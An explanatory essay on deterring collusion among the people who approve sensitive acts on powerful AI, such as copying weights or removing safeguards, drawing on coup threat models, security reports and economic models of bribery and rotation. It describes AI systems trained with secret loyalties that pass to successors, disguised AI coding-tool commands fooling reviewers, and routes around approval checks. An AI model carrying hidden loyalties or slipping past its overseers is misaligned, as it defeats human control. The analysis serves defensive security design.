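# Deterring collusion among the people who approve the use of powerful AI

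## What AI approvers guard and how they could collude

Multi-party approval is a safeguard for powerful AI systems. It allows certain acts on a system only after several people consent. Each of these people is an approver, and the approvers for a given class of acts, together with their rules, make up an approval body. The safeguard fails if enough approvers collude, meaning that they secretly agree to approve what the rules forbid. The worst possible result of collusion is a seizure of AI, in which a small group gains control of a powerful system in violation of the rules.

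Much of what approvers guard is the files containing an AI model's weights, the many numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in 2025 that anyone who obtained the weights could use a model without the protections built around the public product. A thief with enough computing power could also retrain it. The files can total several terabytes, so an outsider would need time to copy them over a network, and Anthropic limits outbound traffic for that reason.

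Four acts need a guard. Developers can copy a model's weights, or remove its safeguards, such as the filters that block requests for help with a biological weapon. They can change what the model is trained to obey, for instance by putting one official's orders above the law. They can also run a great many copies of it for a purpose they hide from their colleagues. All four acts have innocent versions. For example, engineers move weights between data centres, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes outside testers measuring dangerous abilities in models whose safeguards the company has reduced for that purpose. A flat ban would stop this work, so somebody has to judge each request.

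### How a small group could use AI to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how control of an AI system could turn into control of a country. Even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders and civil servants to run their ministries, and any of these people may refuse. AI systems that outperform the best human experts and can operate robots would remove that dependence. Forethought argues that this raises the risk of a coup in three ways.

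Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government under military pressure hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots carry out illegal orders.

The loyalty could also be secret, known to no human except the chief executive who ordered it. A chief executive whose engineers are already AI systems could direct them to build a successor with that loyalty, and the successor would pass it on to the next generation, until an army deployed the resulting system.

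A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks and plan strategy. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. The conspirators might not need to control a whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

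Forethought was writing about AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and two of its three routes also require governments or armies to have deployed such AI widely. Part of that gap may close soon, since in October 2026 Anthropic called it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. The forecast doesn't cover military deployment, but it is relevant to secret loyalties because someone would plant them in a laboratory.

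For an approval body, what matters most in this account is the fall in the number of helpers. A plotter who once had to win over officers, ministers and clerks might now need only the people whose consent unlocks the system. The approvers could be the last humans in a position to refuse. (AI that replaces accomplices also removes people who might have confessed, which limits what deterrence can do.)

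### Approval by k of n

If one person held authority over the four guarded acts, that person could misuse it for a bribe, under threat or out of a desire for power, and nobody else would have to know. Dividing the authority rests on the premise, stated in the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, that two or more authorised people are much less likely to collude in wrongdoing than one person is to misbehave alone. That premise is reasonable for everyday office misconduct but less secure when the prize is control of a powerful AI system, because conspirators can share that control and each still gain a great deal.

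The usual rule is "k of n", meaning that the consent of any k of the n approvers is enough. The number k is the quorum. In a body of five with a quorum of three, an engineer files a request with a reason, each approver examines it, and the system releases the weights when the third approver consents. If a program simply counts the consents, whoever administers it can cheat. A stronger design gives each approver, now called a keyholder, a share of a cryptographic key. Any three shares rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing about it.

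Any three of the five approvers can collude to abuse the system, and there are ten possible trios. Any three can also block a request by refusing it, and the body can still act with two members absent. In general, when k of n approvers must agree, any k can collude, any n − k + 1 can block a request, and the body can act with up to n − k absent. Raising the quorum to five would force a plotter to win over everyone, but it would also give each approver a veto and halt all work whenever one of them fell ill.

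Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five has a 10 percent chance of joining a given plot, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them would join is then about 8 percent with a quorum of two, 0.9 percent with three and 0.05 percent with four. But their choices may not be independent. If one chief executive picked all five for their personal loyalty, they may all join or all refuse, and the chance would then stay near 10 percent whatever the quorum.

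### Approval bodies in use and on paper

Anthropic already runs a small version of this. *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a design in which no employee has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time and give a business reason. The company compared this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. By 2025 it had more than 100 security controls in force, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights, and according to its February 2026 risk report, a second employee still had to approve such requests. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

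Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3, does not claim to prevent collusion between the two people in its two-person rule. The standard is meant to withstand most attackers outside governments, but in May 2025 the company narrowed it to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The February 2026 report defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Two employees who could each request access and approve the other's request fit that definition. The two-person rule is meant to keep a single point of compromise from opening the system, and it does make theft harder for someone acting alone.

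A quorum of two is weaker still if the requester can choose whom to ask. If each colleague has the same illustrative 10 percent chance of being willing to collude, a dishonest employee who can approach any of twenty colleagues has about an 88 percent chance that at least one is willing. Asking is risky because an unwilling colleague might report the approach, and much of the work on deterrence aims to increase that risk.

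Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with the highest access would gain little help towards a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic declines to commit to the standard unilaterally, but it plans to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the security of the company's model weights remained at the ASL-3 level in its August 2026 disclosures.

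*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains a stricter rule, still in draft. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists and wants AI developers to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The rule builds on the "dual authorization" control of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which two authorised people must approve a sensitive command. For any operation on weights, the draft adds that at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone who has passed the deepest level of vetting. Cryptography or an approval workflow would enforce the rule. One reason given for the rule is that a company cannot investigate its staff as a government can.

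NIST addresses collusion in one sentence: "To reduce the risk of collusion, organizations consider rotating dual authorization duties." It does not require rotation or specify how often duties should rotate. Evidence on whether rotation works has to come from banks, auditors and public offices. NIST also cautions that waiting for a second approval can cause delay when public safety requires an immediate response.

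The custodian requirement makes it harder to follow the advice to rotate. Deep vetting is slow, so a company will have few custodians, and the same people will approve one another's requests again and again. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions under which economists find collusion easiest. The first is a small group of people who deal with each other repeatedly and can watch each other's conduct. So although vetting makes each custodian less likely to be corrupt, it also creates the sort of group in which corruption spreads most easily.

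In the most ambitious plan, the approvers are countries rather than employees. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes a project in which nine founding members would build advanced AI together: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could carry most decisions alone, but releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

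The encryption is meant to stop the United States from taking the project for itself, and the author proposes it only "if technically feasible". Even if it is feasible, split keys control only the moment of decryption. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, where the United States could physically reach the decrypted weights, so the author also wants all founders to hold kill switches. Thiergart and colleagues address the same weakness with chips that decrypt weights only inside themselves.

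### Collusion and other ways past the approvers

A quorum works best against a dishonest employee acting alone, provided that every route to the model runs through the approvers. Sometimes a route bypasses them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a credential and used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, outside their assigned work. They didn't need to corrupt an approver, because the flaw let them bypass approval. The route stayed open for several weeks, and gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two of them, until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the breach within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights.

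An approver whose key is hacked is innocent. An intruder who steals three keyholders' credentials can approve anything, and threatening to punish the keyholders won't prevent it. The remedy is to protect the keys better. Stolen approvals can look the same to investigators as corrupt ones in a record, so a guilty approver can claim to have been hacked.

An honest approver can be deceived into approving a false request. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, NIST's rule on system changes, therefore expects both approvers to have the skill to judge whether a change matches its description, but skill may not be enough. Anthropic's February 2026 report said that even simple disguises tended to fool employees checking the commands an AI coding tool wanted to run, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless and they had stopped being careful. Approvers who see hundreds of routine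 requests may well become careless in the same way. Deception also suits a plotter because a deceived approver has no crime to confess, and if three of five approvers must consent, two conspirators need to deceive only one inattentive colleague.

Approvers who collude know what they are doing. Idowu and colleagues define collusion as a coordinated departure from the rules by several actors who seek an advantage at others' expense. The conditions they name are repeated contact within a small group, high stakes, barriers that keep newcomers out, weak outside monitoring, and conspirators who can detect and punish cheating among themselves. An approval body for AI could meet most of these conditions, but the last is less likely to hold. A price-fixing cartel runs for years and can punish a member who undercuts the others, whereas a seizure of AI may happen only once. Conspirators who don't expect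 to need one another again have less leverage over each other beforehand, and the winner has less reason to keep promises afterwards.

### The principal, the supervisor and the agent

Jean Tirole set out economists' standard model of corrupt supervisors in 1986. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, cannot see how well an agent works, so the principal hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds evidence about the agent. The supervisor cannot forge evidence but can hide it, and the agent may pay the supervisor to do so. To prevent this, the principal has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay for concealment. Supervision then costs more than it would with an incorruptible supervisor, but it can still be worthwhile.

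In AI approval, the principal is whoever the rules are meant to protect, perhaps a board, a government or the public. The approvers are the supervisors, and the person who requests the guarded act is the agent. These roles can overlap or change, since an approver may also make requests, and a chief executive who has acted for the principal may later lead the conspiracy. The bribe can also be much larger than in an ordinary firm, where the agent can offer only part of what the concealment is worth, often a modest sum. Someone plotting to seize AI can offer a share in enormous power, which no salary or bonus will match.

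Tirole's model nonetheless shows that the principal can deter collusion by making evidence harder to hide, making the bribe less certain to arrive, or increasing the penalty for being caught. The principal can then calculate whether a conspiracy is still worthwhile for its members. Five tools can help. Rotation replaces approvers, or the keys they hold, so that a plotter cannot count on a bribed approver still being there when the request arrives. A tamper-evident log records every request and consent so that any later change or deletion can be detected. Audits re-examine past approvals, and planted tests are forbidden requests that overseers send to see whether approvers refuse and report them. Leniency reduces or cancels the punishment of a conspirator who reports the plot, so each member has reason to fear that another will confess first. Rewards pay people who report a conspiracy, but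 these people also need protection against retaliation because they may be reporting their own boss.

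## Calculating whether a conspiracy pays

An approver invited to join a plot can compare what they would gain if it succeeded with what they would lose if it failed. If the likely loss is greater, a purely self-interested approver will refuse. Rotation, logs, audits, leniency and rewards each change at least one number in that comparison, and some of the numbers matter much more than others.

### Becker's rule for ordinary crime

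The economist Gary Becker assumed in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. Suppose an offence brings a gain G, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing a sum F. An offender who cares only about the average result expects G − pF, so the punishment deters when pF, the offender's exposure, is greater than G. If a fraud brings $10,000 and half of all such frauds end in conviction, the punishment must be as bad as losing more than $20,000 to deter it.

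Prison fits the same formula because Becker expressed the cost of a sentence in money, as the earnings a prisoner loses plus the value the prisoner places on freedom. A penalty can therefore exceed everything an offender owns, and the same sentence costs more to people who could earn more outside prison, including many engineers and executives at AI companies.

Doubling the chance of conviction deters an offender who is indifferent to risk exactly as well as doubling the punishment does. Raising the chance of conviction requires more police and courts, while a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker concluded that a state facing such offenders could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. But in the early estimates he cited from American states, which covered seven serious crimes such as burglary and car theft, the chance of conviction usually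 had more effect than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, this means the offenders like risk. Vetted employees are probably more cautious than car thieves, though the few who would consider seizing AI may not be.

### When success cancels the punishment

A burglar who gets away can still go to prison years later, but people who seize a powerful AI system may not face that risk, because they may control the courts or be able to defy them. Any punishment has to come before their plot reaches the point of no return, after which nobody can stop them.

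Let s be the chance that the plot passes the point of no return, G the gain to one member if it does, and F the penalty for that member if the authorities catch the plot earlier. The member can expect to gain sG and to lose (1 − s)F. The penalty therefore deters when

(1 − s)F > sG

which is the same as saying that F must be greater than G × s/(1 − s).

Gordon Tullock, one of the first economists to study coups, reasoned about rebels in much the same way in the 1970s. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015) turned his reasoning into an equation. A rebel who acts to gain a post in the new government gets it only if the old government falls, and is punished only if the old government survives. For a rebel who is neutral towards risk, Apolte's equation reduces to the inequality above.

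Suppose each member's share of a successful seizure is worth $1 billion. The penalty must exceed about $10.1 million if the plot has a 1 percent chance of success, about $111 million at 10 percent, $1 billion at 50 percent, and $9 billion at 90 percent.

Few people could pay even the smallest of these sums, so most of the penalty would have to take some other form. If dismissal, financial ruin and a long prison sentence are together as bad for an approver as losing $20 million (an illustrative figure), the penalty deters as long as s is below F/(F + G), which is about 2 percent. Doubling the penalty to $40 million would raise that limit to only 3.8 percent.

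Halving the chance of success, s, deters slightly more than doubling the penalty, F. Lowering s matters more because there is more room to lower s than to raise F. A person's wealth and lifespan limit the penalty, whereas better locks and earlier detection might cut the chance of success by a factor of ten or a hundred. Lowering s also stops some plots by people whom no penalty would deter.

Becker's way of saving money works badly here for a related reason. Catching fewer offenders gives a plot more time to pass the point of no return. If weaker detection let s rise from 0.01 to 0.1, the penalty would have to be eleven times as large to make up for it.

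The inequality overstates deterrence because it assumes that every failed plot is punished. Some conspirators will lose their nerve and stop without anyone noticing. If c is the chance that the authorities catch the plot in time, deterrence requires cF to exceed sG. With s at 0.1 and c at 0.3, the penalty needed to deter a conspirator whose share is $1 billion rises from $111 million to $333 million.

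The value of G is also uncertain. A dollar figure overstates the temptation for someone who wants to be rich, because a second half-billion dollars adds less to most people's lives than the first. It may understate the temptation for someone who wants power or believes that seizing the system would save the country.

Plotters also have to guess s, and their guess depends partly on what they expect their colleagues to do. In Apolte's model, each rebel's chance of success rises with the number of others the rebel expects to join. If enough people expect a rebellion, joining becomes safer, more people join, and the expectation comes true. Below a critical level of expected support, joining becomes riskier and people drop out until nobody is disloyal. An approver who would refuse an offer if they were the first to hear it might therefore accept if they believed that two colleagues had already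 agreed.

### Evidence from coups

There is no record of AI seizures from which to estimate s, and coups are the closest event with a long history. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register of coups in every country, lists 472 that succeeded between 1945 and early 2026, 408 attempts that failed, and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. About 54 percent of launched coups succeeded, or 41 percent of all recorded plots. If s matched the rate for launched coups, a penalty would have to be about 16 percent larger than the prize to deter plotters.

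That figure is a poor guide to the odds of a plot among approvers. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of punishment, so the success rate measures the odds at which they are willing to act. Plots with worse odds never start, so they don't appear in the data. In the notation used here, plotters act once s reaches F/(F + G), and a success rate near one-half means they fear the penalty about as much as they want the prize. Capozza's model also explains why the success rate has barely moved while attempts have become much rarer.

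If plotters do behave this way, a lower s should prevent attempts. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) examined one common precaution, "counterbalancing", in which a ruler maintains other armed forces alongside the army. Drawing on data on security forces in many countries and sixteen case studies, it concluded that counterbalancing makes a coup less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. But counterbalancing was not associated with fewer attempts, according to Hamilton College's account of the study.

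These results are hard to reconcile. In Capozza's model, worse odds reduce the number of attempts and leave the success rate unchanged, whereas De Bruin found a lower success rate and no fall in attempts. Plotters may misjudge their chances. Rulers may also be more likely to counterbalance when they expect a coup, in which case De Bruin's comparison would understate deterrence. Lowering s helps on both accounts because fewer seizures succeed, but De Bruin's evidence is a reason to plan for attempts even when they are unlikely to succeed.

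### The risk of recruiting

Suppose that a plotter needs m recruits to reach the quorum and that each person approached reports the plot with chance r. If the people decide independently, the plot survives recruitment with chance

(1 − r)^m

With a quorum of three, an approver who starts a plot needs two recruits. If r is 0.1, the plot has a 0.81 chance of surviving. If r is 0.4, the chance falls to 0.36. A chief executive who does not sit on the approval body has to recruit all three approvers, which lowers the chances to 0.73 and 0.22. Leniency, rewards and protection against retaliation are all ways to raise r.

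Decisions to report, like the willingness to join a plot, may not be independent. If all the approvers made the same decision, the chance of survival with r at 0.4 would stay at 0.6 no matter how many the plotter had to approach.

The formula also counts everyone who does not report as a recruit. In practice, some people will refuse and say nothing, and the plotter will have to ask somebody else and run the risk again. Suppose that 30 percent of those approached would join, 10 percent would report, and the rest would do neither. If the plotter can keep asking new people, the chance of gaining one recruit before anyone reports is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. For two recruits it is 56 percent, compared with 81 percent under the simpler formula. A small approval body lowers these chances further, because the plotter may run out of people to ask.

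People who join a conspiracy later face better odds. The organiser bears the risk of every attempt to recruit someone, while the last person to join hears of the plot only after the earlier attempts have succeeded. A penalty that deters the organiser may therefore not deter the last recruit. But someone must still be willing to start the plot at the worse odds.

Niccolò Machiavelli made a similar argument without the algebra in *Of Conspiracies*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* from the early sixteenth century. He wrote that a plotter may find one or two people who would die for him, but once more than three or four know the secret, treachery or carelessness will expose it. Even a man who hates the prince may betray the plot, because he can expect a reward for revealing it. Machiavelli knew of exceptions, including the Pazzi conspiracy against Lorenzo and Giuliano de' Medici, which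 stayed secret until the conspirators struck even though more than fifty people were in on it.

He advised plotters to leave their accomplices no time to inform on them. In one of his examples, a Persian noble told six others about a plot against a usurper, and some of them asked for time to think. Darius, one of the six, replied that he would accuse them all unless they acted at once. They did, and the plot succeeded. An approver who first hears of a plot minutes before the forbidden request arrives similarly has little time to report it. A compulsory wait between approval and release would provide that time.

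Machiavelli also warned plotters never to put anything in writing, because they can deny what a single witness says. When the Roman commander Plautianus ordered a tribune to murder the emperor Severus, the tribune asked for the order in writing and then used it to convict him. An approver who receives only a spoken hint has no such document and may keep quiet for fear of not being believed.

Modern estimates suggest that small groups seldom give themselves away. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a formula of the same form, with a yearly chance of a leak in place of r, and estimated that chance from three exposed scandals. The lowest estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year, from mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The highest was 245 in a million, from flawed forensic work at the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Even at the highest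 rate, three conspirators would have less than a one in a thousand chance of a leak in a year.

These rates are too low to use as values of r. Grimes deliberately chose figures that favoured secrecy, for example by counting all 30,000 of the agency's staff as participants, although far fewer probably knew of the programme. He also measured how often people expose something already under way, not how they respond to an invitation to join a crime. Still, his estimates make it unwise to rely on a three-person plot leaking by itself. Machiavelli's informers could hope for a reward from the prince and feared death if they stayed silent. An approval body that wants a high r will also need to give its members reasons to inform.

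### The price of a long-lived key

Researchers can price collusion on a blockchain because keyholders can be required to post a deposit. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) describes a lottery whose keyholders jointly produce the winning number after ticket sales close. A quorum that colluded could compute the number early and buy the winning ticket. Under the paper's scheme, an automatic escrow service rewards a keyholder who proves that the collusion took place and confiscates everyone else's deposit, so each conspirator does best by reporting the others.

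Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, ask how large the penalty must be when a stolen key keeps working. Their main example is a committee that keeps transactions secret while they wait to enter a blockchain. Users encrypt their transactions, and the committee decrypts each batch only after the system has fixed its order, so traders can't see a large purchase coming and buy ahead of it. A quorum of the committee could secretly rebuild the key and sell it to a trader. A key that opens one batch lets the trader profit only once, but if the committee uses the same key for years, a single sale exposes every later batch and the conspirators can charge for all of them.

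The model divides time into rounds. The value of round t, written v_t, is what the conspirators could earn from early access to that round's data. A leak in round t opens a certain set of rounds, which may be round t alone or every round from then on. Because later money is worth less than money now, a discount factor δ of at most 1 shrinks the value of each successive round. The leak is then worth

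Λ_t = the sum of δ^(j − t) × v_j over every round j that the leak opens

Lin and colleagues prove that a penalty deters a group of conspirators if and only if the group's exposure is at least Λ_t, the value of a leak in round t, for every round t. They assume that a leak becomes public and that the leakers lose their place on the committee, so a group can leak only once and must choose when. If a leak in any round is worth more than the exposure, the group can behave honestly until that round and leak then. Otherwise, no leak is profitable. Becker's rule is the special case in which a leak opens only its own round.

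The exposure therefore has to match the key's value at its peak, which can be far above its typical value. For example, Lin and colleagues use data on 196,691 attacks in which traders on the Ethereum blockchain exploited advance sight of other people's transactions. The median profit was $24, and the largest was $20,084.

In their worked example, each period is worth at most $50,000 to the conspirators and δ is 0.95. A permanent key requires an exposure of $50,000/(1 − 0.95), or $1,000,000. A key that the committee replaces every four periods requires $50,000 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or about $185,494. If each key lasts a single period, $50,000 is enough. The third column of the table divides these sums among three conspirators, the smallest group that can act under a quorum of three.

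| Life of the key | Exposure needed for the group | Exposure per conspirator, quorum of three |
|---|---|---|
| One period | $50,000 | $16,667 |
| Four periods | $185,494 | $61,831 |
| Permanent | $1,000,000 | $333,333 |

The third column assumes that a larger group could earn no more than three people could. If a larger group could earn more, the overseers must divide the value each group could earn by its number of members, for each group size from k to n, and set the individual penalty at the highest result. For example, if all five members of a committee could together earn twice as much as three, the group of five would be harder to deter.

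In the same example, a realistic penalty covers only short-lived keys. If the authorities have a 40 percent chance of tracing a leak and then impose a fine of $500,000, the exposure is $200,000. That is four times what a one-period key requires and just enough for a four-period key, but only a fifth of what a permanent key requires. Without discounting, every round is worth the same, so a key that works for a thousand rounds needs a thousand times the exposure of a key that works for one, and the gap between short-lived and permanent keys has no limit. Lin and colleagues propose either shortening the key's life or making the penalty grow with every round the buyer reads.

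Some designs only appear to shorten a key's life. Shutter, a system already in use, has a separate key for each period but derives them all from shares of a longer-lived key. A quorum that can produce one period's key also has enough shares to produce the others, so its exposure has to cover everything until the long-lived key is replaced. Replacing committee members does not solve the problem if the old key still works, so rotation has to replace the key too.

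### Applying the key model to AI

How well these results apply to AI depends on which guarded act the keyholders permit. If they let a conspirator run copies of a model on the developer's own computers, the conspirator can lose access when the developer changes the key. A short-lived key then limits what the conspirator gains from one corrupt approval, much as it does on a blockchain.

Copying the weights is different because a thief with a decrypted copy no longer needs the key. A new key protects only later models, so the leak of the stolen model is permanent, however short the old key's life was. Lin and colleagues describe a related difficulty with secret ballots, which officials never publish. A leaked key can decrypt ballots from past elections as well as future ones, so the threshold in their theorem becomes only a lower bound on the exposure needed. The same is true when a key also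 protects a developer's older models.

Replacing a key also achieves little while the culprits remain unidentified, because they would receive the new key along with everyone else and could sell it too. Lin and colleagues point out that a group able to keep leaking after a single penalty would collect the value of every later round, so even one-period keys would need as much exposure as a permanent key.

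The model's most serious limit is that it fixes the value of each round, and the penalty, in advance. It excludes acts that change what is possible later, such as a forged blockchain transaction that alters the balances on which later transactions depend. Seizing AI is such an act, because conspirators who gain control of a system on Monday can use it on Tuesday to gain further access, rewrite the approval body's rules or escape punishment. The value of each day then depends on what they did the day before, and their risk of punishment may fall to zero partway through. Replacing the $50,000 with a larger sum would not give the right penalty for such a plot.

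Key lifetime still matters for a seizure because it affects s. Suppose each day of stolen access gives the conspirators a 1 percent chance of passing the point of no return. A key that expires after one day holds s to 1 percent, and with $1 billion at stake for each member, the penalty must exceed $10.1 million. Ten days of access raise s to 9.6 percent and the penalty to about $106 million. Thirty days raise s to 26 percent and the penalty to about $352 million. If the conspirators could use the first few days to disable monitoring, their chance of success per day would rise, and the penalty needed would grow faster.

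## Selecting and rotating approvers

Random selection keeps a plotter from knowing in advance which approvers to corrupt, and rotation limits how long a corrupt approver stays useful to the plotter. To use both, the overseers first build a pool of approvers with varied employers and loyalties, then draw a panel from it at random for each request. They limit how long anyone can serve and require absences during which another person does the approver's work. They also replace the keys whenever the membership changes.

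### Building the pool

Approvers who owe their jobs to the same person may all join the same plot. Suppose a panel of five is drawn at random from a pool of twenty, with five people each from the developer, a government agency, an audit firm and a university. If all five from one employer colluded, they would fill at least three seats in 7.3 percent of draws. Limiting each employer to two seats per panel lowers that figure to zero.

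The rule works only if an approver's employer is a good guide to their loyalty. It fails if the developer funds the university's laboratory, or if the developer's chief executive chose the auditors. Each employer should therefore appoint its own approvers, who should disclose any income from other sources.

Vetting limits the size of the pool. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would rescreen custodians, its most deeply vetted people, every 13 months, so a pool of twenty custodians would need about eighteen rescreenings a year. If only four of the twenty people in the pool are custodians, and every operation on weights needs one, each custodian will sit on at least a quarter of the panels for those operations on average, and a plotter can guess fairly well who will fill that seat.

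### Drawing a panel

There are 15,504 ways to draw a panel of five from twenty approvers. If four of the twenty are conspirators, 480 of those panels contain exactly three conspirators and 16 contain all four. With a quorum of three, the conspirators control 496 panels, or 3.2 percent.

A plotter can improve these odds by recruiting more people, but each person approached might report the plot. The table combines the two effects for a plotter outside the pool, such as a chief executive. As before, r is the chance that a person approached reports the plot, and the calculation assumes that anyone approached who doesn't report it joins.

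| Conspirators in a pool of 20 | Chance of controlling one panel | Overall chance of success, r = 0.1 | Overall chance of success, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 13% | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 79% | 20% | 0.1% |

Compared with a fixed panel of five, the random draw cuts the plotter's best chance from 73 to 20 percent when r is 0.1, and from 22 to 0.6 percent when r is 0.4. The reduction is proportionally much larger when people are more willing to report, because the draw mainly makes the plotter approach more of them.

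The benefit disappears if the plotter learns the names early enough to approach only those five. The overseers should draw the panel shortly before the vote and hide its membership from the requester. The compulsory wait that gives honest approvers time to report should come after the vote. The overseers also need to lock the text of the request before the draw. Otherwise a plotter could file a harmless request, wait for a friendly panel and then change the text.

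### Limiting retries

A 3.2 percent chance of control per draw adds up if the plotter can draw repeatedly. With thirty unrestricted draws, four conspirators would gain control at least once about 62 percent of the time, because the chance of failing every time is 0.968 to the power of 30, or about 38 percent. With only three draws, their chance of gaining control at least once is 9 percent.

Employees exploit retries when a system allows them. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied loans that depended on whether an applicant's data passed a cut-off. The loan officers earned more when they lent more, and they increasingly entered an application several times until it passed. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default.

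The 62 percent figure applies only if failed attempts have no consequences for the plotter. But whenever the four conspirators fail to win a panel, at least three honest people sit on it, and any of them may report a suspicious request. A plotter would therefore prefer to see who is on the panel and, if the draw is unfavorable, withdraw the request before anyone reads it. To prevent this, the overseers can count a withdrawal as a refusal and send any revised version back to the same panel. They should also enter every draw in the tamper-evident log, including draws to replace a sick member.

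A limit on resubmissions does not stop an engineer from filing thirty separate requests, each with a plausible purpose and its own panel. Raising the quorum does more against this tactic. If four of the five panel members must consent, four conspirators in the pool have a 0.1 percent chance of controlling any given panel and about a 3 percent chance of controlling at least one of thirty. This requirement also lets any two members block a request, which may be acceptable for rare acts such as moving weights out of a secure building.

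### When insiders rig the draw

Whoever runs a random draw can rig it. Customs officials in Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, appear to have done so for years. Under official rules, the customs computer system was supposed to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random, with more going to inspectors who worked faster. An inspector who handled 6 percent of all declarations should therefore have handled about 6 percent of those from each customs broker, an agent who files declarations for importers.

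In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) compared these expected shares with the actual ones. They simulated the random assignment thousands of times to find pairs of brokers and inspectors who met more often than chance could explain. These pairs handled about 10 percent of declarations. The goods in these declarations carried higher taxes and lower declared prices than usual, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and recorded fraud less often. The researchers estimate that the average suspect declaration would have yielded 26 percent more tax without the scheme.

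They did not observe any bribes. They infer that brokers paid the customs IT staff, or a port manager who could override the computer, to assign the inspector the brokers wanted.

In November 2017 the customs service handed the draw to an outside company, GasyNet, and the suspicious pairings almost vanished, but they returned about four months later. IT staff had apparently learned to switch off the automatic notice that told GasyNet about new declarations, so GasyNet never drew an inspector for them. About 7 percent of declarations bypassed the draw, and they tended to go to inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before. The declarations that GasyNet did assign showed hardly any sign of manipulation.

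Insiders can get around an outside body's honest random draw by keeping a request from reaching that body. Comparing GasyNet's list with the list of goods that had cleared customs was enough to identify the missing declarations, but the bypass lasted roughly eight months before it came to light. A plot to seize AI could finish in far less time. The system that carries out a guarded act should do so only if it can match the act to a recorded draw, and the people who maintain that check should not also run the approval software.

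### Evidence on rotating people

Most direct evidence that rotation reduces bribery comes from laboratories. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999; final version published in a journal in 2004) describes an experiment at the University of Bonn. Participants, mostly students, played a firm or an official for thirty rounds, under instructions that never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, an experimental currency later exchanged for cash. If the official accepted, the experimenters tripled the sum and both players ran a 0.3 percent risk of losing all their earnings.

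The official then chose between an honest decision and a harmful one that gave the firm 20 talers more, cost the official 6, and took 3 from each of the sixteen other participants. In one version the same firm and official played together throughout, while in the other the computer formed new pairs every round. Changing the pairs cut the average bribe from 2.93 to 1.65 talers and the share of harmful decisions from 43.3 to 14.3 percent.

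An official who has already taken a bribe gains nothing in that round by returning the favour. With a fixed partner, however, returning it may bring another bribe in the next round, and rotation removes this incentive. Some participants still returned the favour to strangers, so one decision in seven was harmful even with rotation.

Later experiments give clearer evidence that rotation deters officials than that it deters the people who bribe them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, tested officials who had committed to returning the favour. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered a bribe, but officials accepted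 fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

These results may overstate how well rotation protects against a seizure of AI. A plotter who needs only one corrupt decision, and offers an enormous prize for it, does not depend on a long series of bribes. Rotation would probably help more before the plot, by making it harder for colleagues to learn through small favours whom they can trust.

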